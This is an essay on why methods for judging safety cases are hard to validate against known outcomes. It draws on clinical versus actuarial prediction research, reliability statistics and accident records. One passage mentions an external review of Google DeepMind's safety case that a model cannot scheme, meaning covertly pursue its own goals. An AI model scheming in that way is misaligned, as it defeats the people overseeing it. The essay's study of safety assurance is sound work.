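# The criterion problem: what methods for judging safety arguments can be checked against

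## What does it take to validate a way of judging safety arguments?

A safety case is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railway signalling, military equipment, oil platforms and medical devices, often because a standard or contract requires one. Someone then has to judge whether the case is good enough. Engineers have devised many methods for this, from careful reading by an expert to formulas that produce a number. To show that one method works better than another, we would have to compare their verdicts with answers already known to be right, and such answers are very hard to find for safety arguments.

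### A safety case in miniature

Infusion pumps feed drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a set rate. A 2014 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, reported that many pumps had design problems that makers could have corrected during validation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale in the United States, therefore issued guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), that calls on makers to submit a safety case before selling a new or modified pump. *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015) quotes the FDA's definition of a safety case: "a structured argument, supported by a body of valid scientific evidence" that the pump adequately addresses the hazards of its intended use.

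A much simplified, invented case for a pump that delivers painkillers might run like this:

- Top claim: the pump is acceptably safe for adult patients on a hospital ward.
  - Sub-claim: it never delivers more than 5 per cent above the set rate. Evidence: flow measurements on 40 pumps.
  - Sub-claim: it stops and sounds an alarm when air enters the tube. Evidence: bench tests with injected bubbles.
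  - Sub-claim: nurses can program it without dosing errors. Evidence: a trial with 30 nurses.

The top claim is the conclusion that everything else is there to support. The safety argument is the chain of reasoning that links the evidence to it, and much of that chain is easy to overlook. The bench tests support the alarm sub-claim only if the sensor in the test was the sensor in the finished pump. The three sub-claims support the top claim only if there is no further serious hazard, such as a failing battery. Engineers call a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference a defeater, and the forgotten battery is one. Older safety standards mostly list the evidence a maker must produce. The chief novelty of the safety case, according to the NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, is that the argument itself is on paper, where a reader can attack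 it. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers properties such as security.)

A certification authority usually decides whether to accept a safety case. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), it accepts a case that has no major flaws in reasoning or weaknesses in evidence, and the review is mostly manual, slow and dependent on considerable expertise. In Britain it is an offence to operate an offshore oil or gas installation without an accepted safety case, according to the Health and Safety Executive's guidance on *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how an outside team reviewed Google DeepMind's case that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue goals of its own covertly. Each member first noted concerns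 alone, and the team then built counter-cases.

### Judgement and formulas

An assessment method is any procedure for judging how strong a safety argument is. The most common is holistic judgement, in which an expert weighs everything mentally and reaches a view. Researchers who study prediction call this "clinical" judgement, after the clinicians who practised it. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. All of them had used review by peers or independent readers, 12 had also searched for defeaters, and nine had worked through checklists. One interviewee recalled that the first search for defeaters found about 25 problems in a product, all of which its earlier safety cases had missed.

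The other family of methods produces a number. The analyst assigns a value to each piece of evidence or low-level claim, and an algorithm carries the values up through the argument to the top claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give a worked example for a car's camera system that has to spot traffic cones. Subjective Logic splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With *r* successes, *s* failures and a constant *W*, here 2, that stands for prior ignorance,

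belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

In testing, the system found 2,334 cones and missed 106. This gives a belief of 2,334 / 2,442, or 0.9558, in the claim about its performance, with 0.0434 for disbelief and 0.0008 for uncertainty. Herd and colleagues then add further uncertainty to account for what they do not know about the quality of the test data. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not establish whether finding 95.66 per cent of the cones should translate into a belief of 0.9558 in a safety claim, or how large the added uncertainty should be.

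Actuarial rules are the fixed formulas or tables that insurers and parole boards use to turn coded facts into predictions, and they are derived from recorded outcomes or checked against them. Psychologists who compared clinical with actuarial prediction could look up what had happened to each person. The cone formula can look like such a rule, and it uses real test counts, but nobody derived it from a record of which safety claims later proved true.

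Of the 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed, only two had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 held a negative opinion of such methods. One complained that you "don't really know if they work or not", and a review by Graydon and Holloway had already called for further validation before anyone relies on them. One participant also doubted holistic review, saying the industry relied on peer review more than was comfortable. Nine of the 19 raised what the interviewers labelled "confidence in confidence", the problem of knowing whether any assessment, numerical or not, deserves trust. The investigators drew the sample from their own professional contacts, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. Still, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), AI developers would ideally state their confidence in a top claim as a probability.

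### Safe systems, strong arguments and good assessors

Validating an assessment method means showing that its verdicts track what they are supposed to measure. Three questions are often confused here. The first is whether the system, in this case the pump, is safe. The second is how well the argument's evidence and reasoning support its top claim. The third, which validation has to answer, is how well the assessor, whether a person or a formula, tells strong arguments from weak ones.

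The answers can come apart, as four imaginary pumps illustrate.

| | The pump is safe | The pump is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The argument looks strong** | The maker tested the pump as sold against every listed hazard, and it works. | The documents are just as tidy, but the bubble tests used an older sensor and nobody noticed. The new sensor misses bubbles. |
| **The argument looks weak** | The maker admits to testing only the older sensor. The new one happens to work well. | The maker admits to testing only the older sensor. The new one misses bubbles. |

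A reviewer who rejects the pump in the lower left corner has judged the argument correctly, even though the pump would have harmed no one. In the upper right corner, the reviewer missed a flaw. But if the maker had tested the right sensor thoroughly, and the harm had come from a chemical reaction nobody had reason to suspect, the argument would have been strong and the reviewer would have made no mistake. The pump would still have been just as unsafe, because a strong argument doesn't make safety certain. If a perfect assessor gave each of 100 pumps a 95 per cent chance of being safe, about five of them should turn out unsafe. A single unsafe pump is therefore weak evidence about the reviewer who passed it. Assessing the reviewer takes a long run of verdicts and an independent measure of what the right verdicts were.

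### The criterion problem

That independent measure of the right answer is called the criterion, and an assessment method's verdicts are checked against it. The word comes from personnel psychology, where people who built hiring tests needed to know who had gone on to do the job well. Bingham and Freyd, in *Procedures in employment psychology* (1926), describe an investigation that had to be abandoned "for lack of a sound criterion". They also saw that success depends on who defines it. Some toolmakers took pride in moving often between factories to broaden their skill, while the employer wanted someone good at making his particular tools. Similarly, a pump maker who wants quick approval might disagree with a patient on the ward about what a good safety review is.

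The fullest early treatment of the criterion problem came out of the Second World War, when American psychologists had to select large numbers of aircrew. Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, distinguished criteria by their distance from the real goal. The ultimate criterion is the goal itself, which for a bombardier is dropping bombs with maximum precision on the target under combat conditions. Such criteria are "rarely, if ever, available", because they are distant in time and place, depend on many other factors and are hard to measure, so researchers use substitutes. An immediate criterion is the earliest one available, such as graduation from primary flight training. Intermediate criteria arrive later, such as gunnery scores in advanced training or a superior officer's rating in the combat theatre. Thorndike classed even that rating as intermediate, because the aim was to find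 men who would fight well rather than earn good ratings.

The scheme applies fairly directly to safety arguments. The ultimate criterion would be whether top claims prove true over the whole service lives of many systems. Defects that turn up in the first years of use are an intermediate criterion. The regulator's acceptance is an immediate criterion and, like the officer's rating, is someone's opinion about whether the top claims will prove true.

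The aircrew programme's record, retold in the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), shows how much the choice of substitute can matter. The Army Air Forces sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their test scores, and slightly more than 70 per cent washed out. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands washed out, compared with 23.9 per cent in the highest, so the tests predicted training results well. Later the Navy, in work led by John Jenkins, whose 1946 article was titled "Validity for What?", asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name the men they would and would not want flying beside them. None of the tests predicted those nominations to any marked degree, and the Army's separate study of combat performance had the same result.

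The result does not prove that the tests were useless for predicting performance in combat. The nominations were also opinions, and the pilots who reached the Pacific had already passed selection and training. Thorndike found test results from groups thinned out in this way "particularly knotty" to interpret. But anyone who looked only at the training figures would have had no warning that the tests might not predict performance in combat.

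Validity is how closely an assessment method's verdicts track what they are supposed to measure. Reliability is how closely verdicts on the same argument agree between assessors or occasions. Criteria also need both, but Thorndike treated the two very differently. Some reliability is necessary, because pure noise cannot correlate with anything. Beyond that, low reliability only weakens the relationships one finds, and a larger sample makes up for it. But a larger sample cannot fix a criterion that measures the wrong thing. His example was a vocabulary test that predicts gunnery school grades well but is worthless for picking combat gunners. Similarly, a method for scoring safety cases could predict regulators' approval very well by rewarding clear prose and neat diagrams.

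Psychologists call a criterion deficient if it leaves out part of what matters, and contaminated if it includes something that does not belong. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top test score and then rates that employee's work. That rating partly reflects the score it is supposed to check. Similarly, a panel that knows a formula's score for a safety case before giving its own verdict is no longer an independent check on the formula. A criterion that counts only deaths is deficient because it misses a pump that injures patients without killing them.

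The base rate, the share of cases that have the property being looked for, can also make a poor method look good. In the pilot experiment, someone who predicted failure for every applicant would have been right about seven times in ten. If five in every 100 safety cases contain a serious hidden flaw, a reviewer who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but finds none of the flaws.

Personnel psychologists never found a way around these problems, and they came to treat the criterion itself as something that needs validating. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) traces this shift through 75 years of the field's work.

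### What anyone knows about safety cases

Safety engineering has far less to build on. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, found "little empirical evidence" of what benefits safety cases deliver, and warned of a crisis of legitimacy. They took up seven claims that Rinehart and colleagues had drawn from the literature in 2017:

- safety cases succeed where they are suitable;
- they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone;
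- they allocate responsibility better;
- they organise information better;
- they meet modern certification challenges;
- they offer an efficient route to certification;
- they are a practical way to establish due diligence.

The support for these came from a literature with very little systematic empirical work and from interviews in which practitioners reported on themselves. None of the seven concerns whether a reviewer can tell a sound safety argument from an unsound one.

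Habli and colleagues see sensible reasons to expect some benefit from safety cases, and they point out that just as little is known about whether most other safety activities work. Testing is hard because few safety cases are public, companies cannot share data, and the accidents in question are extremely rare. They sketch a study that would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software, one of them a structured safety case, by counting safety events caused by software over five years of operation. It would be expensive, and they doubt that managers would pay to assure the same system more than once. The study would also test only whether writing a safety case makes an aircraft safer, not whether the people or formulas that judge the case can tell a good one from a bad one.

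## How did research on clinical and actuarial prediction use recorded outcomes?

Psychologists have run this kind of comparison many times, on predictions about people instead of safety cases. An expert weighs the facts about a prisoner, patient or student and predicts what will happen, a clerk puts the same facts through a formula, and a researcher later checks both predictions against the recorded outcome. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), the American psychologist Paul Meehl put this comparison at the centre of applied psychology. His 1954 book covered about 20 studies, and after a later correction to one of them, the experts had not done better than the formula in any.

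### Counting points for parolees

The Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess in 1928. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe it as the earliest comparison of clinical and actuarial prediction they know of. Burgess used the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, so he already knew how each parole had turned out. He scored each man on 21 facts in his file, such as the type of offence, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, giving one point for each fact in the man's favour. He then grouped the men by score and calculated the share of each group that had violated parole. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the resulting table, which covers 1,000 men.

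| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Three prison psychiatrists, who had access to all 21 facts, had also judged the men's prospects. They were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting success but much less accurate at predicting failure. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every man.

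Accounts differ on where the points came from. Grove and Meehl write that expert opinion determined which facts were favourable. According to Schuessler, Burgess gave a point wherever a man's category had a lower violation rate than the whole sample. If Schuessler is right, Burgess built and tested the rule on the same outcomes, which tends to make a rule look more accurate than it is. The effect is probably small with thousands of cases and no weights to tune. Still, one of the ground rules in Meehl's book was that a formula must not benefit from chance patterns in the sample it came from (restated in Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*). The usual safeguard is to test the formula on new cases.

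The table is less powerful than it looks. Its figures imply that 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, so predicting success for everybody would have produced 285 mistakes. Using the table to predict failure for every man with six points or fewer would have correctly identified 76 violators and misclassified 34 other men, making 243 mistakes in all, about 15 per cent fewer. Ohlin and Duncan later did the same calculation for 22 published parole tables and found an average reduction of 16 per cent. The rule was more accurate than the psychiatrists, at least at predicting failure, but most of the uncertainty remained.

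Recorded outcomes also revealed errors in the rule itself. Illinois drew up a larger table in 1938, and Hakeem compared its predictions with what happened to 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. Violation rates had fallen at every score, and the table overestimated them by about 13 per cent on average. Ohlin found the same error in a longer run of 8,013 parolees. He then worked out a yearly correction, using the fairly constant relation between violations in the first year of parole and violations over all five years. Discovering that the table was out of date and correcting it both required a steady supply of new results.

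This criterion also had gaps. Dawes and colleagues point out that only a small minority of offences are recorded, so some of the men counted as "successes" had reoffended without being caught. Parole boards also see results only for the people they release. In a Pennsylvania study of the late 1970s, the board granted parole in 84.7 per cent of 743 cases, and about a quarter of the parolees failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes (the largest correlation was 0.06), while a formula using three facts had a very modest correlation of 0.22. A defender of the interviewers could reply that they had been good at identifying the people who should stay in prison, which the data cannot test. Dawes and colleagues answer that this is a guess without evidence, and that critics need a new guess for every study. Their answer is reasonable after dozens of studies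 with the same result. The gap would matter more in safety engineering, where a device that a regulator rejects never goes on sale, so nobody finds out whether the rejection was right.

### What made the comparisons fair

Grove later led a meta-analysis, a pooled statistical review, of every such study his team could find. It covered work published in English since the 1920s on health or human behaviour. The formulas had to be "mechanical", which means that the same inputs always give exactly the same prediction. Some were regression equations fitted to data, others were plain sums or computer programs. To make it into the review, a study also had to meet some conditions that stopped either side from winning unfairly:

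- Expert and formula had to predict for the same people. Otherwise one of them might simply have had the easier cases. For this reason the team excluded some comparisons in which experts could reserve judgement on hard cases while the formula had to answer.
- The two had to have the same information, or one had to have everything the other had plus something more. If each had facts that the other lacked, the team left the study out.
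- The study had to report accuracy as a number, such as a hit rate or a correlation with the outcome. A bare statement that the methods "did not differ significantly" was not enough.

In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula. This bias favours the experts, so it can explain an expert's win but not a formula's. Dawes and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system did. The specialist may have combined the facts better or may just have known more of them. A later, more developed version of the system did better than such judgements.

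The team found 136 studies that qualified. They counted one method as more accurate only if its lead was about as large as the gap between a 50 and a 60 per cent hit rate. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the expert was more accurate in eight. Those eight studies had no obvious feature in common, and the experts' experience and professional training made little difference to how they compared with the formula. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) still describe the finding as robust in personnel and educational selection, although practitioners in those fields seldom act on it.

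Formulas and experts tied in nearly half the studies, although people often retell the result as "formulas beat experts". Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because a formula usually costs less. That saving would matter little to a regulator who wants to know which of two methods is more likely to catch a fatal flaw.

### When the judges also rate the results

In some studies, the outcome was itself a judgement. Wittman (1941) built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman weighted its 30 items, many of them impressionistic, by judgement, drawing on earlier research. Psychiatric staff made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment began. After treatment, staff decided at a meeting how far each patient had improved.

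| Result according to the staff meeting | Psychiatrists' correct forecasts | Scale's correct forecasts | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slight improvement | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Improvement | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Great improvement | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

Over all 343 patients, the scale scored roughly 81 per cent and the psychiatrists roughly 45 per cent. Grove and Meehl infer that the criterion was probably contaminated somewhat in the psychiatrists' favour. Staff who remember predicting a recovery may be more likely to see one.

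The contamination does little harm to this study's conclusion because it favored the psychiatrists, who still did worse. If they had done better, the study would have been almost worthless, since nobody could have told how much of their lead came from judging their own predictions. The same problem would arise if the engineers who approved a safety case also decided later whether the system had been "acceptably safe".

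### What the Hodgkin's doctors had noticed

A study by Einhorn (1972) used a very clear criterion, survival time. Expert pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable. They rated each biopsy on nine features they considered relevant and then rated the disease's overall severity. All 193 patients died, so Einhorn knew how long each had survived.

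The doctors' overall ratings did not predict survival. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that the correlations were all virtually zero and that some ran in the wrong direction. But when Einhorn put the doctors' ratings of the separate features into a regression formula, they modestly but reliably predicted survival. The doctors had observed features that helped predict survival, but lost that information when they combined their observations into an overall rating.

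The doctors were rating severity rather than forecasting a date of death, but a severity rating that has nothing to do with how long the patient lives isn't much use. The ratings alone would not have revealed the problem. The doctors were qualified, they had looked at relevant features, and their overall verdicts presumably seemed sensible to them. Comparing the ratings with 193 survival times showed that the features helped predict survival but the overall verdicts did not.

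Dawes concludes from this and similar work that people are generally good at choosing what to look at and coding what they see, but bad at combining that information. *Making decisions from an interview* reports a test of the same idea on a large database of structured interviews with a recorded criterion. Ratings on separate dimensions, combined by formula, again did better than the interviewers' global judgement. A reviewer of a safety case both notices weaknesses and combines them into a verdict, so Einhorn's result should probably worry safety engineers most.

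### What an actuarial rule needs

These studies depended on conditions that their authors could mostly take for granted.

- There were many cases. Burgess had 3,000, and even Einhorn had 193.
- Somebody other than the judge recorded the outcome. Wittman's study shows what happens when this fails.
- The wait was short, or already over. Burgess used old records, and the Pennsylvania researchers followed parolees for one year. A slower example is a set of hunches about 150 prisoners that a researcher collected from fellow inmates in 1934. Others could check them for 110 of the men only by 1950, and they turned out slightly less accurate than Burgess's method.
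- There were enough cases for each predictor. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 or 20 observations per predictor before fitted weights do better on new cases than simply counting every predictor equally. A rule that scored 20 features of a safety case would therefore need 300 to 400 cases with known outcomes.

Someone also has to know whether each predictor raises or lowers the risk. Hardly anyone disputes that more earlier convictions mean a worse parole risk. It is less clear whether finding and resolving 25 defeaters counts for or against a safety case, because the search may have been unusually thorough or the product may have been unusually bad.

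Safety cases meet none of the conditions in the list. Few are public, their top claims cover service lives that may last decades, and the regulator's acceptance is only another judge's opinion.

### Does the formula's advantage carry over?

Some people would still apply the 136 studies to safety arguments and presume that a formula will do at least as well as an expert reader. This presumption has some support, because the studies covered recovery from cancer, kinds of jaundice, business failures and football games, and the result hardly varied. Grove and Meehl place the burden of proof on anyone who claims an exception and say that person should name the field and run the comparison.

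One explanation for these results doesn't depend on the subject matter. People cannot work out the best weights for many facts, and they do not apply their own weights consistently. A supermarket clerk who estimated the bill by glancing at a full trolley would do badly, and would do worse if the pricing rule were more complicated. A safety reviewer who has to combine dozens of pieces of evidence has the same limits. The reviewer may also be worse placed than a psychiatrist, who at least sees some patients again.

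Dawes discusses what to do when the criterion is missing. A graduate school wants to admit students who will flourish professionally, but nobody can measure that until some 20 years after they graduate. The school still has a fair idea which facts about applicants predict success, so he suggests adding those up instead of relying on intuition. Critics told him that experts might do better than a formula at predicting important, long-range outcomes. He answered that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that there is no reason to think expert judgement would lose accuracy more slowly than a formula.

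Grove and Meehl stress that actuarial procedures are only one kind of mechanical procedure, and the traffic-cone calculation by Herd and colleagues is mechanical but not actuarial. Some successful formulas in the 136 studies, including Wittman's scale, also had weights that nobody had fitted to outcomes, but the researchers checked all of these formulas against outcomes afterwards. That some unfitted formulas passed this check is poor evidence that a different one, for a different task, would pass it too.

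Safety arguments also differ in structure from parole scores. A parole score adds up points, so a good job record can make up for a bad school record, but accurate flow measurements on an infusion pump cannot make up for a sensor that misses air bubbles. Meehl gave a well-known example of a single fact that should override a formula. The formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we then learn that he has a broken leg in a hip cast, so he will obviously stay at home.

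Grove and Meehl warn clinicians against being too quick to see "broken legs", special facts that justify overriding a formula. When expert and formula agree, they are equally accurate, so experts who were usually right when they disagreed with the formula would be more accurate than it overall. The studies show that they are not. This does not quite prove that deliberate overrides are mistaken, because many disagreements arise from experts weighting information inconsistently rather than from a special fact. Grove and Meehl concede this, and they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

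They also explain that the real broken leg is different because anyone can verify the cast and nobody disputes the physical law that keeps the professor at home. For the same reason, they allow that prediction from theory is plausible in sciences such as astronomy or chemistry, which have a nearly complete theory and accurate measurements of everything that enters it. They think no social science meets these conditions. Some engineering questions do, such as whether the pump's new sensor detects a bubble, which is a matter of physics. An engineer who notices that the tests used the old sensor has found something very like a broken leg. Whether tired nurses will program the pump correctly is much closer to the questions on which experts did badly.

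The research gives more reason to distrust an expert's overall verdict than to trust any particular formula for safety arguments. It would support asking reviewers to record their separate observations before combining them, as Einhorn's doctors did. It doesn't show how a regulator should combine those observations, and Grove and Meehl's argument about the burden of proof is much weaker where neither side can run the comparison. They advised a clinic that doubted an imported formula to have a clerk tally hits and misses until a few hundred cases had built up. A pump regulator could start such a tally now, but serious accidents are so rare that it would record very few.

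## Why can accident records not validate judgements of safety arguments?

A regulator can easily calculate how long to observe a single system before its accident count shows whether it meets a safety target. For the strictest targets, the wait is impossibly long. Checking the people and formulas that judge safety arguments takes far more data, because it requires comparing many systems.

### The rule of three

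Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it is used, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run like this, we can ask how large *p* could be before the run would have been surprising, with a chance of only 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

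By the rule of three, after *n* trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. If an infusion pump's alarm has worked in all 300 tests, it could still fail as often as once in 100 times.

The rule also gives the length of test needed to support a target failure rate. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Supporting it takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a system that just meets this requirement has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. This implies that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in its lifetime, so 30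 such fleets would have to fly until retirement without a catastrophic failure to support the requirement.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion missions of ten hours each. One copy of the system would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They also asked whether engineers could shorten the wait by extrapolating from how fast a program improves as its bugs are removed. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

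Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change a person's beliefs. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without one is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). This person must see a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of a billion more. Someone who starts confident needs less testing, but most of their final confidence comes from the starting belief.

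They applied the same reasoning to methods of building software. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12. A reviewer whose last ten approvals all turned out well would deserve about the same trust, but only if someone knew that they had turned out well. Nobody would know this for systems with a one-in-a-billion target.

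Testing works much better for modest targets. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and by the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that it is practical in every case. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had ever set a universal numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers now allow very long simulated tests, but that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment is right. Some targets had also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear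 plant had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the one for a newer reactor design proposed for Britain no more than once in a billion.

### Comparing strong arguments with weak ones

The discussion so far concerns whether one system is safe. To validate an assessment method, we would have to show that systems whose arguments it rates as strong have fewer catastrophes than those whose arguments it rates as weak.

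Suppose that the method is very good. Systems with weak arguments have a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over their service lives (*p*₁), and those with strong arguments have a 1 in 10,000 chance (*p*₂). We want a study with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The usual approximation for the number of systems needed in each group is

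*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. Putting in the two risks gives

*n* = 7.84 × 0.001099 / 0.00000081 ≈ 10,600.

The study would therefore follow about 21,200 systems until they retired, with about 11 catastrophes expected in the weak group and one in the strong group. The approximation can be unreliable with so few events, but an exact calculation gives almost the same power, about 79 per cent.

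A tenfold difference is also generous to the method. If the difference is smaller, or catastrophes are rarer, the study has to grow.

| Risk with a weak argument | Risk with a strong argument | Systems needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 106,500 |

Showing that one method is better than another takes even more systems. Two sensible methods will give the same verdict on most arguments, and we can learn which method is better only from the systems where their verdicts differ. Suppose the verdicts differ for one system in five, and the risk differs tenfold between the systems that only the first method rates as strong and those that only the second does. We would then need 21,200 systems with differing verdicts, which means about 106,000 systems in total.

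Each of these systems also needs its own safety argument. A thousand aircraft of one design rely largely on the same argument, so for this purpose they count as roughly one system. The world has only a little over 400 working nuclear power reactors, and many share designs.

### Obstacles that a larger sample would not remove

Even in an enormous industry, it would be hard to find 10,600 systems in service with weak arguments, because regulators are supposed to reject them. As with prisoners refused parole, nobody learns how a rejected system would have performed. Some systems with weak arguments are approved, perhaps because the engineers gave the regulator reassuring facts that they had left out of the safety case. These systems are probably safer than the rejected ones, so studying them would make the ratings look less useful than they are. The Army Air Forces' pilot experiment avoided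 this problem by admitting everyone. To copy it, a regulator would have to license 10,600 systems with weak arguments and expect about 11 catastrophes.

Good reviews also prevent the accidents that would have shown they were right. Suppose a reviewer notices that the bubble tests on a pump used the wrong sensor. The maker fits a better sensor, and the pump never harms anyone. The accident record makes the review look like a false alarm, because the reviewer called the argument weak and nothing happened. If makers repaired nine in ten of the weakly argued systems until they were as safe as the rest, the risk in the weak group would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1.9 in 10,000. The study would then need about 281,000 systems in each group instead of 10,600. If makers repaired all of them, no study of outcomes could detect the reviewer's skill. Rating the arguments again after the repairs would not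 help much, because nearly all of them would then be strong.

Systems change while their accident records build up. The Space Shuttle flew 135 times over 30 years, and its risk changed too much for those flights to count as repeated trials of the same vehicle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's final risk model to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. The estimated risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after major events such as the loss of Challenger and Columbia, and ended up almost ten times lower. Some changes increased the risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) describes how NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam, in response to a workplace safety directive. More debris then struck the spacecraft, and the estimated risk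 rose by about 80 per cent. In nuclear power, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) found that the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70 per cent after Chernobyl. By the time a study had enough accidents, its findings would apply to old designs and probably to an old version of the assessment method.

After an accident, somebody still has to decide whether the safety argument was at fault. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives a clear example of a bad argument. The Fukushima nuclear complex had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of losing 12 of them together would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami of 2011 disabled 12 at once. Other cases are less clear. The Chernobyl accident began with operator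 errors that risk analyses of the time did not cover, and people can disagree about whether a reviewer should have demanded that they did. Benjamin and colleagues count even Fukushima as a known risk that may have come up by bad luck, though they concede that others would call it an underappreciated one. Settling such questions requires expert opinion, which the accident record was supposed to replace.

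A system with a weak argument can also be safe by luck, like the pump whose untested sensor happened to work. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, distinguish uncertainty about how a system will behave from uncertainty about the assessment. Even real dangers usually cause no accident. In the example above, 999 of every 1,000 systems with weak arguments never have a catastrophe, so one safe service life raises the odds that the argument was strong by less than a tenth of one per cent. The Shuttle had 24 safe flights before Challenger was lost. NASA later modelled the risk on the first flight as 1 in 12. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about one in eight.

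Reviewers therefore have little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that experience builds expertise only when people get clear feedback, and people who estimate the risk of major accidents hardly ever do. They also repeat a claim that nobody could ever demonstrate even the lowest of the four safety levels in IEC 61508, a widely used standard. That claim goes too far, because for equipment that acts only on demand, the lowest level allows up to one failure in ten demands, which 30 tests without a failure would support. Their point about feedback still holds for the most serious accidents.

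### Pooling plants, flights and industries

Combining records gives a study more accidents to work with, and some fields have plenty. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 attempted rocket launches between 1957 and 1999. At failure rates this high, a study would need only about 350 independent cases in each group to tell a 12 per cent risk from a 6 per cent risk.

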